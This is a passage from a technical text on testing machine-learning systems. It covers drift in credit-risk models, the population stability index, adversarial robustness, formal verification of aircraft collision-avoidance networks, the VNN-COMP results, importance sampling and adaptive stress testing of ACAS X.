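The simplest way for a lender to test a model over time is to train it on earlier loans and test it on later ones. *Drift Happens* (2026) sets out a fuller version as a grid, in which each row is a model trained on data up to a given date and each column is a test period. The "decay" is the difference between a model's performance on the last period in its training data and its performance on later periods.

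Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, examined one such gap using public data from the US online lender LendingClub. They trained three types of model on 134,804 loans from 2013 and tested them on 293,057 loans from 2016. Before running the tests, they wrote down their limits in a dated record.

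They first checked ranking, measured as how often a model gives a randomly chosen borrower who defaults a higher risk than a randomly chosen one who repays. Guessing would score 0.5. The three models scored between 0.61 and 0.65 on held-out 2013 loans and between 0.62 and 0.66 on 2016 loans. All three passed, since any drop had to be less than 0.02.

The models failed on calibration, which is whether predicted probabilities match actual default rates. The default rate in the data rose from 15.6% to 23.3%, and the models' predictions were off by an average of 7 to 8 percentage points, above the limit of 5. A bank that used the models only to rank applicants would not have noticed the problem, but one that used the predictions to set interest rates would have charged too little.

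Adding the same constant to *z* in every prediction cut the error to between 0.5 and 2.9 points. The two default rates suggest a constant of about 0.5, which turns a predicted 10% into roughly 15%. A lender could not have made this exact correction in 2016, because the constant depends on defaults that had not yet happened. Training new models on 2016 loans improved the ranking by less than 0.02, which suggests that the old models still used the right facts about borrowers.

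Shoeibi and colleagues also checked whether their tests could detect a change in the link between borrowers' details and default. They altered some of the 2016 outcomes according to a fixed rule. The tests responded clearly only when the rule changed 9.2% of the outcomes, and then only for one type of model, so they could have missed a smaller real change.

The rise in defaults may be partly an artefact of the dataset, which leaves out loans that were still open when LendingClub's records ended. It therefore includes 2016 loans that defaulted early but excludes those that borrowers were still repaying on time. Shoeibi and colleagues could not separate this effect from a real change in borrowers.

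In *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026), three models all ranked later borrowers by default risk somewhat less accurately than borrowers from the development period. The same model performed best in both periods, so the test still supported the developers' choice.

### The population stability index

While a lender waits to see which new borrowers default, it can check whether the applicants have changed. Banks commonly use the population stability index (PSI) for this. The analyst divides the model's scores into bands and compares the share of people in each band in the development data, *p*, with the share now, *q*:

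PSI = Σ (*q* − *p*) · ln(*q*/*p*)

Suppose the bands each held a fifth of the original applicants, and new applicants are riskier:

| Predicted risk | Development share *p* | Current share *q* | (*q* − *p*) · ln(*q*/*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 20% | 10% | 0.069 |
| Low | 20% | 15% | 0.014 |
| Middle | 20% | 20% | 0.000 |
| High | 20% | 25% | 0.011 |
| Highest | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.135 |

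By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 warrants investigation, and anything higher is a major shift. The rule does not account for sample size. With ten bands and only 100 new applicants, the index averages about 0.09 even if nothing has changed.

The PSI also doesn't measure whether predictions are correct. In the table, the model's rating of the new applicants as riskier may be correct. Conversely, if the same kinds of people apply but more of them default, the index stays near zero while the predictions become wrong. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, measure changes in borrowers' details with other statistics, such as the largest gap between the old and new cumulative shares (15 percentage points in the table). When the shift is moderate, their rule leaves the model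 unchanged unless its calibration has also become poor.

### Inputs altered on purpose

Noise affects a model at random, whereas a person who wants a particular output can look for the change that produces it. Engineers describe resistance to such changes with the idea of local robustness. A model *f* is locally robust at an input *x*, within a distance *ε*, if

*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ with ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ *ε*

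For images, the distance is often the largest change to any single pixel value. If *ε* is 1 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, a person could not see the difference.

A simple model shows why tests with random noise are a poor guide to deliberate attacks. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of *n* pixel values, with weights of equal size *b*. If noise moves each value up or down by *ε* at random, most of the effects cancel, and the output typically changes by about *εb*√*n*. An attacker who knows the weights can move every value in the harmful direction, which changes the output by *εbn*, or √*n* times as much. A colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels contains about 3.1 million values, so the factor is about 1,770. Neural networks of the kind described earlier behave like weighted sums when their inputs change only slightly, so attackers calculate the harmful direction for each pixel value,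 change the values slightly in that direction, and repeat.

A loan applicant can misstate their income but cannot alter their record of missed payments, which comes from a credit agency. Suppose the bank declines anyone with an estimated risk above 8%, and each extra $10,000 of income lowers *z* by 0.2. An applicant with an estimated risk of 10.9% can then get the loan by overstating income by about $17,000. A tester can make this calculation for every declined applicant to help the bank decide which incomes to verify.

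A successful attack proves that the model is not locally robust at that input, but a failed attack proves very little because it tries only a tiny fraction of the possible changes. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels has 3^2,500 possible versions, a number with 1,193 digits, even if each value can only rise by one, fall by one or stay the same. An attack that moves in small steps can also get stuck where no single step makes the output worse, although a harmful input lies further away. Some defences make this more likely without removing the harmful inputs, so a model can withstand current attacks and still fail against a better one later. To rule out a harmful change within *ε*, engineers need a proof that covers every input in that range. For its dent detector, the MLEAP Consortium obtained meaningful proofs only for changes of about one step in pixel value.

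## Proving properties of a neural network

A test checks one input at a time, while formal verification proves that a stated property holds for every input in a stated set. If *f* is the network, *X* the set of inputs and *Y* the set of acceptable outputs, the claim is

*f*(*x*) ∈ *Y* for every *x* ∈ *X*

Local robustness has this form. *X* contains every image within *ε* of a given photograph, and *Y* contains every output with the same label. Other properties describe a situation in which only some outputs are acceptable. Researchers have often tested their methods on a set of 45 collision-avoidance networks that predate HCAS and compress an early prototype of ACAS Xu. These networks take the three HCAS inputs plus the speeds of both aircraft. They recommend the advisory with the lowest score, not the highest.

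One property is that the networks must never recommend "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching. In numbers, *X* contains every input with

- a distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet;
- a bearing within 0.06 radians (about 3 degrees) of straight ahead;
- a relative heading of at least 3.10 radians (about 178 degrees), so that the aircraft fly almost straight at each other;
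- an own speed of at least 980 feet per second, and at least 960 for the other aircraft.

*Y* contains every output in which "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. The ranges are continuous, so a tester cannot run the network on every point in them. A verifier is a program that tries to prove the property or find a counterexample, an input for which the property is false.

### Bounds and branches

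Consider a network with one input *x*, between −1 and 1, and the output

ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*)

ReLU replaces a negative number with zero. An engineer wants to prove that the output is never more than 1.5.

Interval arithmetic calculates the range of each quantity in turn. Both *x* and −*x* lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. Since 2 is more than 1.5, this doesn't prove the property. The property is still true, because the output is the absolute value of *x*, which never exceeds 1. The calculated range is too wide because interval arithmetic treats the two ReLUs as independent, when both could equal 1 only if *x* were 1 and −1 at once.

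Splitting the range at zero solves the problem. When *x* is between 0 and 1, the second unit is 0 and the sum is at most 1. When *x* is between −1 and 0, the first unit is 0 and the sum is again at most 1. The two halves cover the whole range, so the property holds.

Engineers call the first step "bound propagation" and the repeated splitting "branch and bound". After each split, the verifier calculates bounds for every part, discards the parts where the bounds prove the property, and splits the others again. It can split the range of an input, or it can split on a unit by separately treating the cases where the unit passes its total on and where it outputs zero. Most verifiers also search for counterexamples, using attacks like those that look for harmful changes to an image.

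Better bounds reduce the number of splits needed, so the leading tools bound values with straight lines as well as ranges. For *x* between −1 and 1, ReLU(*x*) never rises above the line (*x* + 1)/2, and ReLU(−*x*) never rises above (1 − *x*)/2. When the verifier adds the two lines, *x* cancels out and leaves an upper bound of 1, which proves the property without any splitting. In a deep network, the gaps between the lines and the true values build up from layer to layer, so the tools still have to split.

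A verifier is sound if it is right whenever it reports a proof or a counterexample. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reports one or the other. Interval arithmetic without splitting is sound but incomplete, since in the example it could not prove a property that was true. An attack is also incomplete, since it never produces a proof.

Each of the 45 networks has 300 units, and each unit either passes its total on or outputs zero, so a complete verifier may have to account for 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90. Within one combination, the network is a linear formula and easy to analyse. The verifier is practical only if it can rule out nearly all the combinations without examining them one by one.

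### Reluplex

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that properties of the collision-avoidance networks could be proved. It also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so in the worst case a verifier's running time can grow very steeply with the size of the network.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. It treats the value of each unit before and after the ReLU as separate variables and lets them disagree for a while. Katz and colleagues illustrate this with the same small network, asking whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output of at least 0.5:

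1. All variables start at 0. The output is too low, so the algorithm raises it to 0.5.
2. The output is the sum of the two units, so the algorithm raises the first unit's result to 0.5.
3. That unit's value before the ReLU is still 0, which does not match, so the algorithm raises it to 0.5 too.
4. This value is *x* itself, so *x* becomes 0.5. The second unit then receives −0.5 and outputs 0, as required.

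All the variables are now consistent, and *x* = 0.5 answers the question without any splitting. Reluplex splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. On the collision-avoidance networks, which have 300 units each, the number of splits in force at once always stayed well below 300. Often, after Reluplex split on about 10% of the units, the bounds determined the rest.

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on a single network and some on many. The times are totals for the checks that finished.

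| Situation and requirement | Proved | Violated | Out of time | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores below a fixed limit | 41 | 0 | 4 | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst choice | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23 |
| 3. Intruder close ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | 0 | 0 | 7.8 |
| 4. Intruder close ahead, moving away more slowly: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
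| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
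| 10. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.5 |

The violations of property 8 exposed a real error. The network disagreed with the lookup table it was meant to reproduce, as simulations had already suggested, and the researchers planned to retrain it. The 35 violations of property 2 came from a fault in the requirement. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away, and the researchers decided that this was acceptable. A proof is useful only to the extent that the property describes what the researchers want, which they learned here only after seeing the counterexamples.

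The size of *X* also affects how hard a property is to prove. Property 3 covers about one part in 40 million of the networks' full input range. Property 7 covers the whole range for one network, and Reluplex could not prove or disprove it. When Katz and colleagues tested local robustness at one input, a proof took 6 seconds for changes of up to 0.01 and about four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

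A solver can also check a network's behavior between the grid points of a lookup table, which a point-by-point comparison does not cover. In an earlier study described by Christensen and colleagues, researchers fixed the speeds of both aircraft and divided the remaining inputs into 304,000 boxes with grid points at their edges. They used bound propagation to check whether the network's advisories agreed with the table throughout each box, and passed the undecided boxes to Reluplex and a similar solver. They kept the table's entries wherever they could not confirm agreement.

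Some useful properties compare two inputs. A lender might want to prove that one more missed payment never lowers an applicant's estimated risk. This is easy to check for logistic regression, where it holds for every applicant if the weight on missed payments is not negative. For a neural network, the verifier has to analyse two copies of the network at once, which doubles the number of units. Katz and colleagues used this approach to check robustness at all inputs simultaneously, but could prove it only for small networks.

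### What current tools can prove

Since 2020, researchers have compared their verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers run every tool on rented cloud machines of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer, so guessing raises its score on average only if more than 15 in 16 guesses are right.

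The organisers usually don't know in advance whether a property holds. When tools disagree, the organisers count the property as false only if a tool supplies a counterexample that they can confirm by running the network on it.

The table combines the main results of *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Wrong answers include cases where a tool reported a counterexample but did not supply it. The set of instances changed between the two years, so a higher count in 2026 does not by itself mean that a tool improved.

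| Tool | Solved, 2025 | Wrong, 2025 | Solved, 2026 | Wrong, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,575 | 0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,092 | 0 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,437 | 5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,101 | 0 | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,872 | 2 | 1,776 | 1 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 1,551 | 14 |
| nnenum | 1,596 | 0 | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 1,439 | 55 | 559 | 2 |

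α,β-CROWN, which combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor, won in both years. In 2026 it solved all but 209 of the 3,373 instances in the main track (94%). Vibecheck came second. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code, and Bak is one of the competition's organisers.

The tools are now much faster than Reluplex was. The competition still includes problems that took Reluplex hours or days, with a limit of about two minutes each. Collins Aerospace has added networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft components from sensor readings. One property to be checked is that the estimate stays stable when up to 16 readings change by between 5% and 40%.

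The 94% does not measure how often a verifier could settle a question an aircraft maker needs answered. The entrants propose many of the problems, vote on which count in the main track, and adjust their tools to them. The main track includes a network with 138 million weights, but only 18 of the instances concern it. Some problem sets leave out easy cases, and others are deliberately hard. One set of 60 instances includes 18 that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle within 1,000 seconds.

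Finding a fault in a network seems to be much easier than proving that there is none. SuperSimple, entered as a baseline, only runs an attack and then calculates straight-line bounds by two methods, without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far short of α,β-CROWN's 1,182, but produced only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982. Some of the difference may come from hardware, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

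### From single outputs to whole encounters

Each of the ten Reluplex properties concerns a single output of a network. In flight, the system runs once a second, the aircraft turns, and the next advisory depends on the new positions and the previous advisory. Every output could satisfy its property and the sequence could still end in a collision. Engineers call a property of one output open-loop and a property of the whole sequence closed-loop.

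Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the 45 networks avoid near mid-air collisions, which they defined as passing within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation. To make the task as easy as they could, they assumed that the sensors were perfect, the aircraft obeyed each advisory at once with an exact turn, and the intruder flew straight at a constant speed. A system that is unsafe under these conditions cannot be safe in general.

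They first rounded all positions, speeds and headings to a grid, so that the networks received only a limited number of different inputs. Then they worked backwards:

1. Divide all possible near collisions into 1,267,200 groups by position, speeds, heading, last advisory and whether the aircraft's vertical separation was changing.
2. For each group, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
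3. Run the networks on those earlier states and keep only the ones where they would have issued the advisory that led to the collision.
4. Repeat until no earlier states remain, which proves the group unreachable, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where encounters begin.
5. Replay any path found this way without the rounding. If the aircraft no longer collide, use a finer grid and try again.

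This usually took less than a minute to find a near collision that also happened without rounding. In one case, a slow aircraft began to turn as soon as a fast intruder came within range, but could not get out of the way in time. Bak and Tran thought that a longer range might fix this, so the networks' imitation of the table may not be the cause. In another, more worrying case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path. A system can reduce total collisions in simulation and still cause some that would not otherwise have happened.

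A third case pointed to a likely cause. A few seconds before the collision, the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right one, just as the intruder's bearing passed directly behind the aircraft. At that point the bearing jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, although the intruder has barely moved.

Random simulation found such cases less easily. Under the same assumptions, each batch of 1.5 million encounters produced an average of about 17 near collisions when the aircraft were at equal altitude and 0.07 when their vertical separation was changing. In 150 million simulations with changing separation, no near collision occurred with the aircraft's own speed above 343 feet per second, while the backward search found one at 964.

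Bak and Tran proved safety when the aircraft's own speed is between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second (about 590 to 710 knots), faster than most airliners cruise. The proof took 32 minutes. It applies to a system that rounds its inputs, so an aircraft would have to round them in the same way. It also covers collisions only at one-second intervals, but two aircraft closing at 2,400 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in less than half a second. Bak and Tran note that others have developed ways to cover the time between checks.

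A verifier can also work forwards, calculating a region that contains every position the aircraft could reach after one second, then after two, and so on. If none of these regions includes a collision, the system is safe. The regions usually also include positions the aircraft could not reach, so an overlap with a collision may be a false alarm.

Researchers used forward analysis to prove safety for HCAS, with the two aircraft flying at 200 and 185 feet per second. The proof took 227 hours of processor time, most of it to analyse the networks over 74 million small regions. The method can allow for sensor errors, inexact turns and slow pilots, which Bak and Tran left out. Their method handled the larger ACAS Xu networks at the same two speeds in about a minute on a machine with 128 processors, but again only for rounded inputs.

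Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, judged that no tool could yet verify the original system over its full range of conditions. When they ran random simulations in which the intruder turned steadily, near collisions rose from about 8 to between 400 and 600 per million encounters. Some of these may be unavoidable, since no system can protect a slow aircraft from a faster one that keeps turning towards it.

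Work on closed-loop proofs continues. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 competition in which teams applied four tools to 12 systems with neural-network controllers. Christensen and colleagues cite a comparison of methods for aircraft collision avoidance which concluded that no existing tool was both complete and able to handle large problems.

### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

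Most proofs treat a network's calculations as exact, but computers round. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0, but subtracting it before adding 1 gives 1. A network adds many numbers in every layer, and different processors may add them in different orders. The effect on the output is usually tiny, but it can determine whether an output near the edge of *Y* falls inside it.

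At VNN-COMP in 2025, some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another. The organisers scored the competition twice, first accepting only exact violations and then also accepting outputs within 0.000001 of a violation. Under the looser rule, wrong answers rose from 2 to 20 for CORA and from 55 to 437 for SobolBox, because each newly accepted counterexample contradicted any tool that had reported a proof for the same instance.

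In 2026 the organisers ran every counterexample in one fixed software setup. A counterexample whose output misses a violation by 0.0001 or less still earns points, but it no longer counts against a tool that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because the result for a borderline input still depends on how the computer runs the network.

Rounding can also cause errors in the verifier's own calculations. Exact fractions would have made Reluplex at least ten times slower, so Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic. They measured the accumulated error at regular intervals and rebuilt the equations when it grew too large, but acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness. PyRAT now allows for rounding in its bounds when it runs on an ordinary processor.

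Engineers can keep a proof valid despite rounding errors by leaving a margin. If the output must stay below 1.5 and they can show that rounding changes it by at most 0.001, they need to prove that the exact output stays below 1.499. Bak and Tran's method avoids the problem by running the network itself instead of reasoning about its layers, so the result also holds for an aircraft whose computer does the same arithmetic in the same order.

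Verifiers also have bugs. Agate, a new tool in the 2026 competition, gave 955 wrong answers or invalid counterexamples, and its author attributed its poor results partly to a last-minute bug. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, but a reported proof covers too many inputs to check that way. The competition therefore includes problems with known answers. One set contains only false properties whose counterexamples are hard for attacks to find, so a tool that reports a proof for one of them almost certainly has a bug.

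A more thorough remedy is for the verifier to write out its proof so that a separate, simpler program can check each step. These proofs can be very long, and *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2026) presents a way to shorten them by removing facts that the verifier derived but did not need. The best version made proofs 37% to 82% shorter and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but verification itself took 7% to 20% longer. The organisers of VNN-COMP hope to eventually require checkable proofs from every tool.

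### Properties of images

The collision-avoidance properties are easy to write down because each input has a physical meaning. An engineer would also like to prove that the runway detector finds the runway in every image that contains one. *X* would then have to be the set of all such images, which nobody can define in terms of pixel values. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, lists this as a basic limit of formal verification, alongside the difficulty of handling large networks.

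Engineers can define a small range around each pixel value in one photograph. A proof for that range does not cover other photographs or the much larger pixel changes caused by fog or rain. The workshop report similarly criticizes research on attacks for often limiting the size of pixel changes, although the changes that matter in practice come from weather or objects in the scene.

Some verification problems describe changes to an image physically. For the MetaRoom problems in VNN-COMP, researchers used a detailed three-dimensional scan of indoor scenes to calculate the range of values each pixel could take as a camera moved forward or turned. They then used a verifier to try to prove that a network would still recognise the object for every combination of pixel values within those ranges. These combinations include every image from the moving camera, but also many that no camera could produce,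 because each pixel can vary separately.

The movements are extremely small, for example a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees either way. At that size, it would take 50,000 proofs to cover one metre of forward movement and 2,000 to cover one degree of rotation. Covering every combination of the two would take 100 million proofs for a single object seen in images of 32 by 56 pixels.

Another approach is to put an image generator in front of the network. In a VNN-COMP problem about an aircraft taxiing by camera, a second neural network takes the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings, and generates the camera image. The verifier treats the generator and the controller as one network with four inputs, so an engineer can state a property for a range of positions on the taxiway. The proof covers every image the generator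 can produce from those inputs. It does not cover a wet taxiway if the generator never learned to produce one, so the developer still has to compare the generated images with real photographs.

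## Searching simulations for likely failures

A simulator can include parts of an encounter that are too complicated for current proofs, such as the complete avoidance software, the pilots and how the aircraft fly. The tester runs many simulated encounters and looks for collisions. These runs can give engineers examples of failures to study and an estimate of how often failures occur. They cannot show that a system never fails, because they cover only the paths simulated.

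### Random simulation

The simplest method, Monte Carlo simulation, draws disturbances such as gusts, turns and sensor errors at random, as often as they occur in reality. Let *f*(*x*) be 1 if a set of disturbances *x* ends in failure and 0 if it does not. After *n* runs, the estimated failure probability is the share of runs that failed:

*μ* ≈ (1/*n*) Σ *f*(*x*ᵢ)

Suppose the true probability of failure is one in a million per run. The tester needs 3 million runs for a 95% chance of seeing even one failure, by the same arithmetic as for failure-free tests. Measuring the probability takes more runs. A count of *k* rare events typically varies by about √*k*, so an estimate with a typical error of 10% needs about 100 failures, or 100 million runs. At one second per run, that takes more than three years on one processor, and all but about 100 of the runs end safely.

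Testers of collision-avoidance systems save most of this effort by starting each run with two aircraft already about to pass close to each other. The *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* used simulated close encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours, ten times the 3 billion failure-free hours needed to support a claim of one failure per billion hours. The reliability of the results depends on how accurately the model that generated the encounters represents real traffic.

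Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2020) reproduce similar results from the United States in *Adaptive Stress Testing*. In nearly 6 million simulated encounters, the probability of a near mid-air collision was 0.0218% with TCAS II and 0.0174% with ACAS Xa, a 20% reduction. These probabilities correspond to more than 1,000 near collisions for each system, enough for a reliable comparison. The reductions were 17% and 54% on two other sets of encounters, so the benefit depends heavily on which encounters the tester simulates.

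### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures more common in the simulator and then corrects for having done so. The tester draws disturbances from an altered distribution *q* instead of the real distribution *p*, and gives each failure a weight:

*μ* ≈ (1/*n*) Σ *f*(*x*ᵢ) · *p*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ)

If a set of disturbances is 1,000 times more common in the simulator than in reality, each failure it causes counts as one thousandth of a failure.

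Suppose an aircraft comes too close to another only if a gust pushes it the wrong way in each of six successive seconds, and each gust has a 1 in 10 chance. The true failure probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The tester raises the chance of each gust to 1 in 2. Now one run in 64 fails, and each failure has a weight of (0.1/0.5)⁶, or 0.000064. In 6,400 runs the tester can expect about 100 failures, which gives

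100 × 0.000064 / 6,400 = 0.000001

This estimate has the same typical error of 10% as one from 100 million ordinary runs.

The method becomes unreliable when *q* rarely produces a kind of failure that is fairly likely under *p*. Suppose a sensor fault with a probability of 1 in 100,000 also makes the aircraft fail in calm air, with no gusts. Six calm seconds have a 53% chance under *p*, so this failure has a probability of about 5.3 in a million and is the more common of the two. In the altered simulator, only one run in 64 is calm, and the tester has a chance of about 1 in 1,000 of seeing the failure in 6,400 runs. The tester will almost certainly report a failure probability of one in a million, with an apparent error of 10%, when the true figure is 6.3 in a million. If the calm-air failure does occur in a run, its weight of (0.9/0.5)⁶, or 34, raises the estimate to about 1 in 190.

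Long simulations make the problem worse because each run's weight is the product of the ratios at every step. A few runs can then have enormous weights and determine the whole estimate.

The ideal *q* would produce only failures, in proportion to their real probabilities. Every run would then have the same weight, equal to the failure probability. The tester would already have to know that probability to build this distribution exactly, but a search that finds likely failures can help to approximate the distribution.

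### How adaptive stress testing works

Adaptive stress testing searches a simulator for the most probable sequence of events that ends in failure. A list of likely failures is more useful to an engineer than a list of possible ones, because almost any system fails if its surroundings are hostile enough. For instance, no car can avoid another that swerves into it at the last moment.

The method uses reinforcement learning, in which a computer learns by trial and error which choices earn the highest total reward. Here the choices are the disturbances. The tester has to supply:

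- a simulator containing the system under test, which may be a sealed program;
- a definition of failure;
- the disturbances the search can control, with a probability for each;
- a measure of how close a run came to failure, such as the smallest distance between the aircraft.

The reward depends on the stage of the run. In the version that Lee and colleagues use, it is

- log *p*(*x* | *s*) for each disturbance *x* chosen in state *s* along the way;
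- a fixed bonus if the run ends in failure;
- −*d* if the run ends without a failure, where *d* is the smallest distance between the aircraft.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the search favors likely paths. Suppose one path to a collision requires three events that each have a 1 in 10 chance, while another requires a single event with a 1 in 10,000 chance. The totals are −6.9 and −9.2, so the first path scores higher. The bonus has to be large enough that a failing path scores higher than a safe one. Otherwise, the reward does not depend on how severe a failure is.

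The distance term guides the search before it has found any failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) first defines the reward without this term, giving every safe run the same infinite penalty. With that reward, a run in which the aircraft missed each other by 600 feet scores no better than one in which they missed by 6,000, so the search is little better than random until it finds a collision. The researchers added the distance term for their aircraft tests.

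They used Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from programs that play the board game Go. It works as follows:

1. Start the simulator from a fixed initial state, such as two aircraft on converging courses.
2. At each second, either try a new random disturbance or reuse an earlier one that led to high rewards.
3. On reaching a situation not yet in the tree, add it, then draw disturbances at random until the run ends.
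4. Add up the rewards and update the average score of each choice made on the way.
5. Repeat thousands of times, and return the path with the highest total reward.

When the search reuses a disturbance, it takes the one with the highest value of

*Q*(*s*, *x*) + *c* √(ln *N*(*s*) / *N*(*s*, *x*))

*Q* is the average total reward after choosing *x* in state *s*, *N*(*s*) is the number of visits to that state, and *N*(*s*, *x*) is the number of times the search chose *x* there. The second term, weighted by the constant *c*, favours disturbances the search has rarely tried, which keeps it from settling too early on the first promising path. Another rule limits how fast new disturbances enter the tree. With the settings Lee and colleagues chose, a state has about 25 disturbances to choose from after 100 visits, so the search can try each one several times.

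The FAA supplied the collision-avoidance software as a compiled program with hidden internal memory, so the search could not save a simulation partway through and return to it. Lee and colleagues had the search choose random seeds instead of disturbances. Each seed always produces the same disturbance in the same situation, so the search can return to any earlier point by restarting and replaying the seeds. An engineer can replay a failure in the same way.

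The result is the most likely failure path that the search found. A longer search might find a likelier one.

### Stress-testing ACAS X

Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS Xa while the FAA was still developing it. ACAS Xa relies on optimised tables, so these studies tested automated decision logic rather than a trained neural network. The search does not examine the software's internal workings, so it would work the same way on a network.

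The two aircraft in each encounter started in positions that were drawn from a statistical model of US radar data and were likely to lead to a near mid-air collision, defined here as passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search controlled how each pilot flew before receiving an advisory, including turns, climbs and changes of speed. The pilot obeyed every advisory exactly, starting five seconds after the first and three seconds after any later one. During an advisory, the search could still change the aircraft's turns and speed, but not its climb or descent. The sensors made no errors.

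The search found a near collision in 18 of 100 encounters, using 2,000 simulated runs per encounter. Lee and colleagues then ran the search and random simulation for equal computing time on a laptop, up to about 40 minutes per encounter. The search found more near collisions as the time increased, and random simulation found none. In a separate test with three aircraft heading for the same point, the search found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters.

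The 18% doesn't measure the danger to passengers, because the search began from positions that were already hazardous and then steered the simulated pilots towards failure. Lee and colleagues give each path a probability density, which can be used to compare similar paths but is not the chance of a collision. For one typical case, the density was 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸.

They sorted the near collisions by hand and found several patterns:

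- The aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting. The advisory told the pilot to climb when the aircraft was above the other, but by the time the pilot obeyed, it was below.
- A pilot first flew hard in the opposite direction to the advisory, then obeyed. The system resolved most such cases unless the first manoeuvre was very aggressive.
- One aircraft turned at about 1.5 times the standard rate while the other descended fast, which left little time to react.
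- Two aircraft were about to pass safely at different altitudes when one suddenly climbed or dived towards the other.
- With three aircraft, all received conflicting messages about who should climb, and the system told them all to keep the same vertical rate.

Most of the near collisions had more than one of these causes, and Lee and colleagues considered many of them extremely unlikely in practice. They also thought the simulator exaggerated the risk of sudden manoeuvres, because it left out the earlier traffic alerts that warn pilots about nearby aircraft. The designers could make ACAS X intervene sooner to allow for sudden manoeuvres, but it would then issue more unnecessary advisories.

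The three-aircraft fault arises because the systems agree in pairs on which aircraft will climb and which will descend. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others normally stays level while they go around it, but this fails if all three receive conflicting messages. The ACAS X developers already knew of the problem, and both they and the TCAS team were working on it.

Lee and colleagues gave their results to the developers and say the results contributed to the safety case for approving ACAS X. They do not name any design change that resulted from the search. The studies therefore show that the search can find a real fault that engineers consider important, but they do not show that it found one the engineers would otherwise have missed.

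### Failures of the new system that the old one avoids

ACAS X could be safer than TCAS II overall and still fail in some encounters that TCAS II handles well. In *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues searched for such encounters by running two simulators side by side, one with each system. Both simulators received the same random seeds, so the pilots flew identically until the two systems gave different advice. The search's reward was higher when the ACAS X aircraft came closer together or collided, and when the TCAS II aircraft stayed further apart.

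The researchers also penalized paths in which a pilot accelerated hard against an advisory. The developers already knew about these failures, and without the penalty the search might have kept returning them.

The search covered 2,700 encounters at three hours each, or about 11 months of processor time. Lee and colleagues kept the ten best paths from each encounter, 27,000 in all. They later swapped the roles of the two systems and searched again.

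| What the search looked for | Paths with a near collision | Starting encounters they came from |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X fails, TCAS II succeeds | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS II fails, ACAS X succeeds | 39 | 22 |

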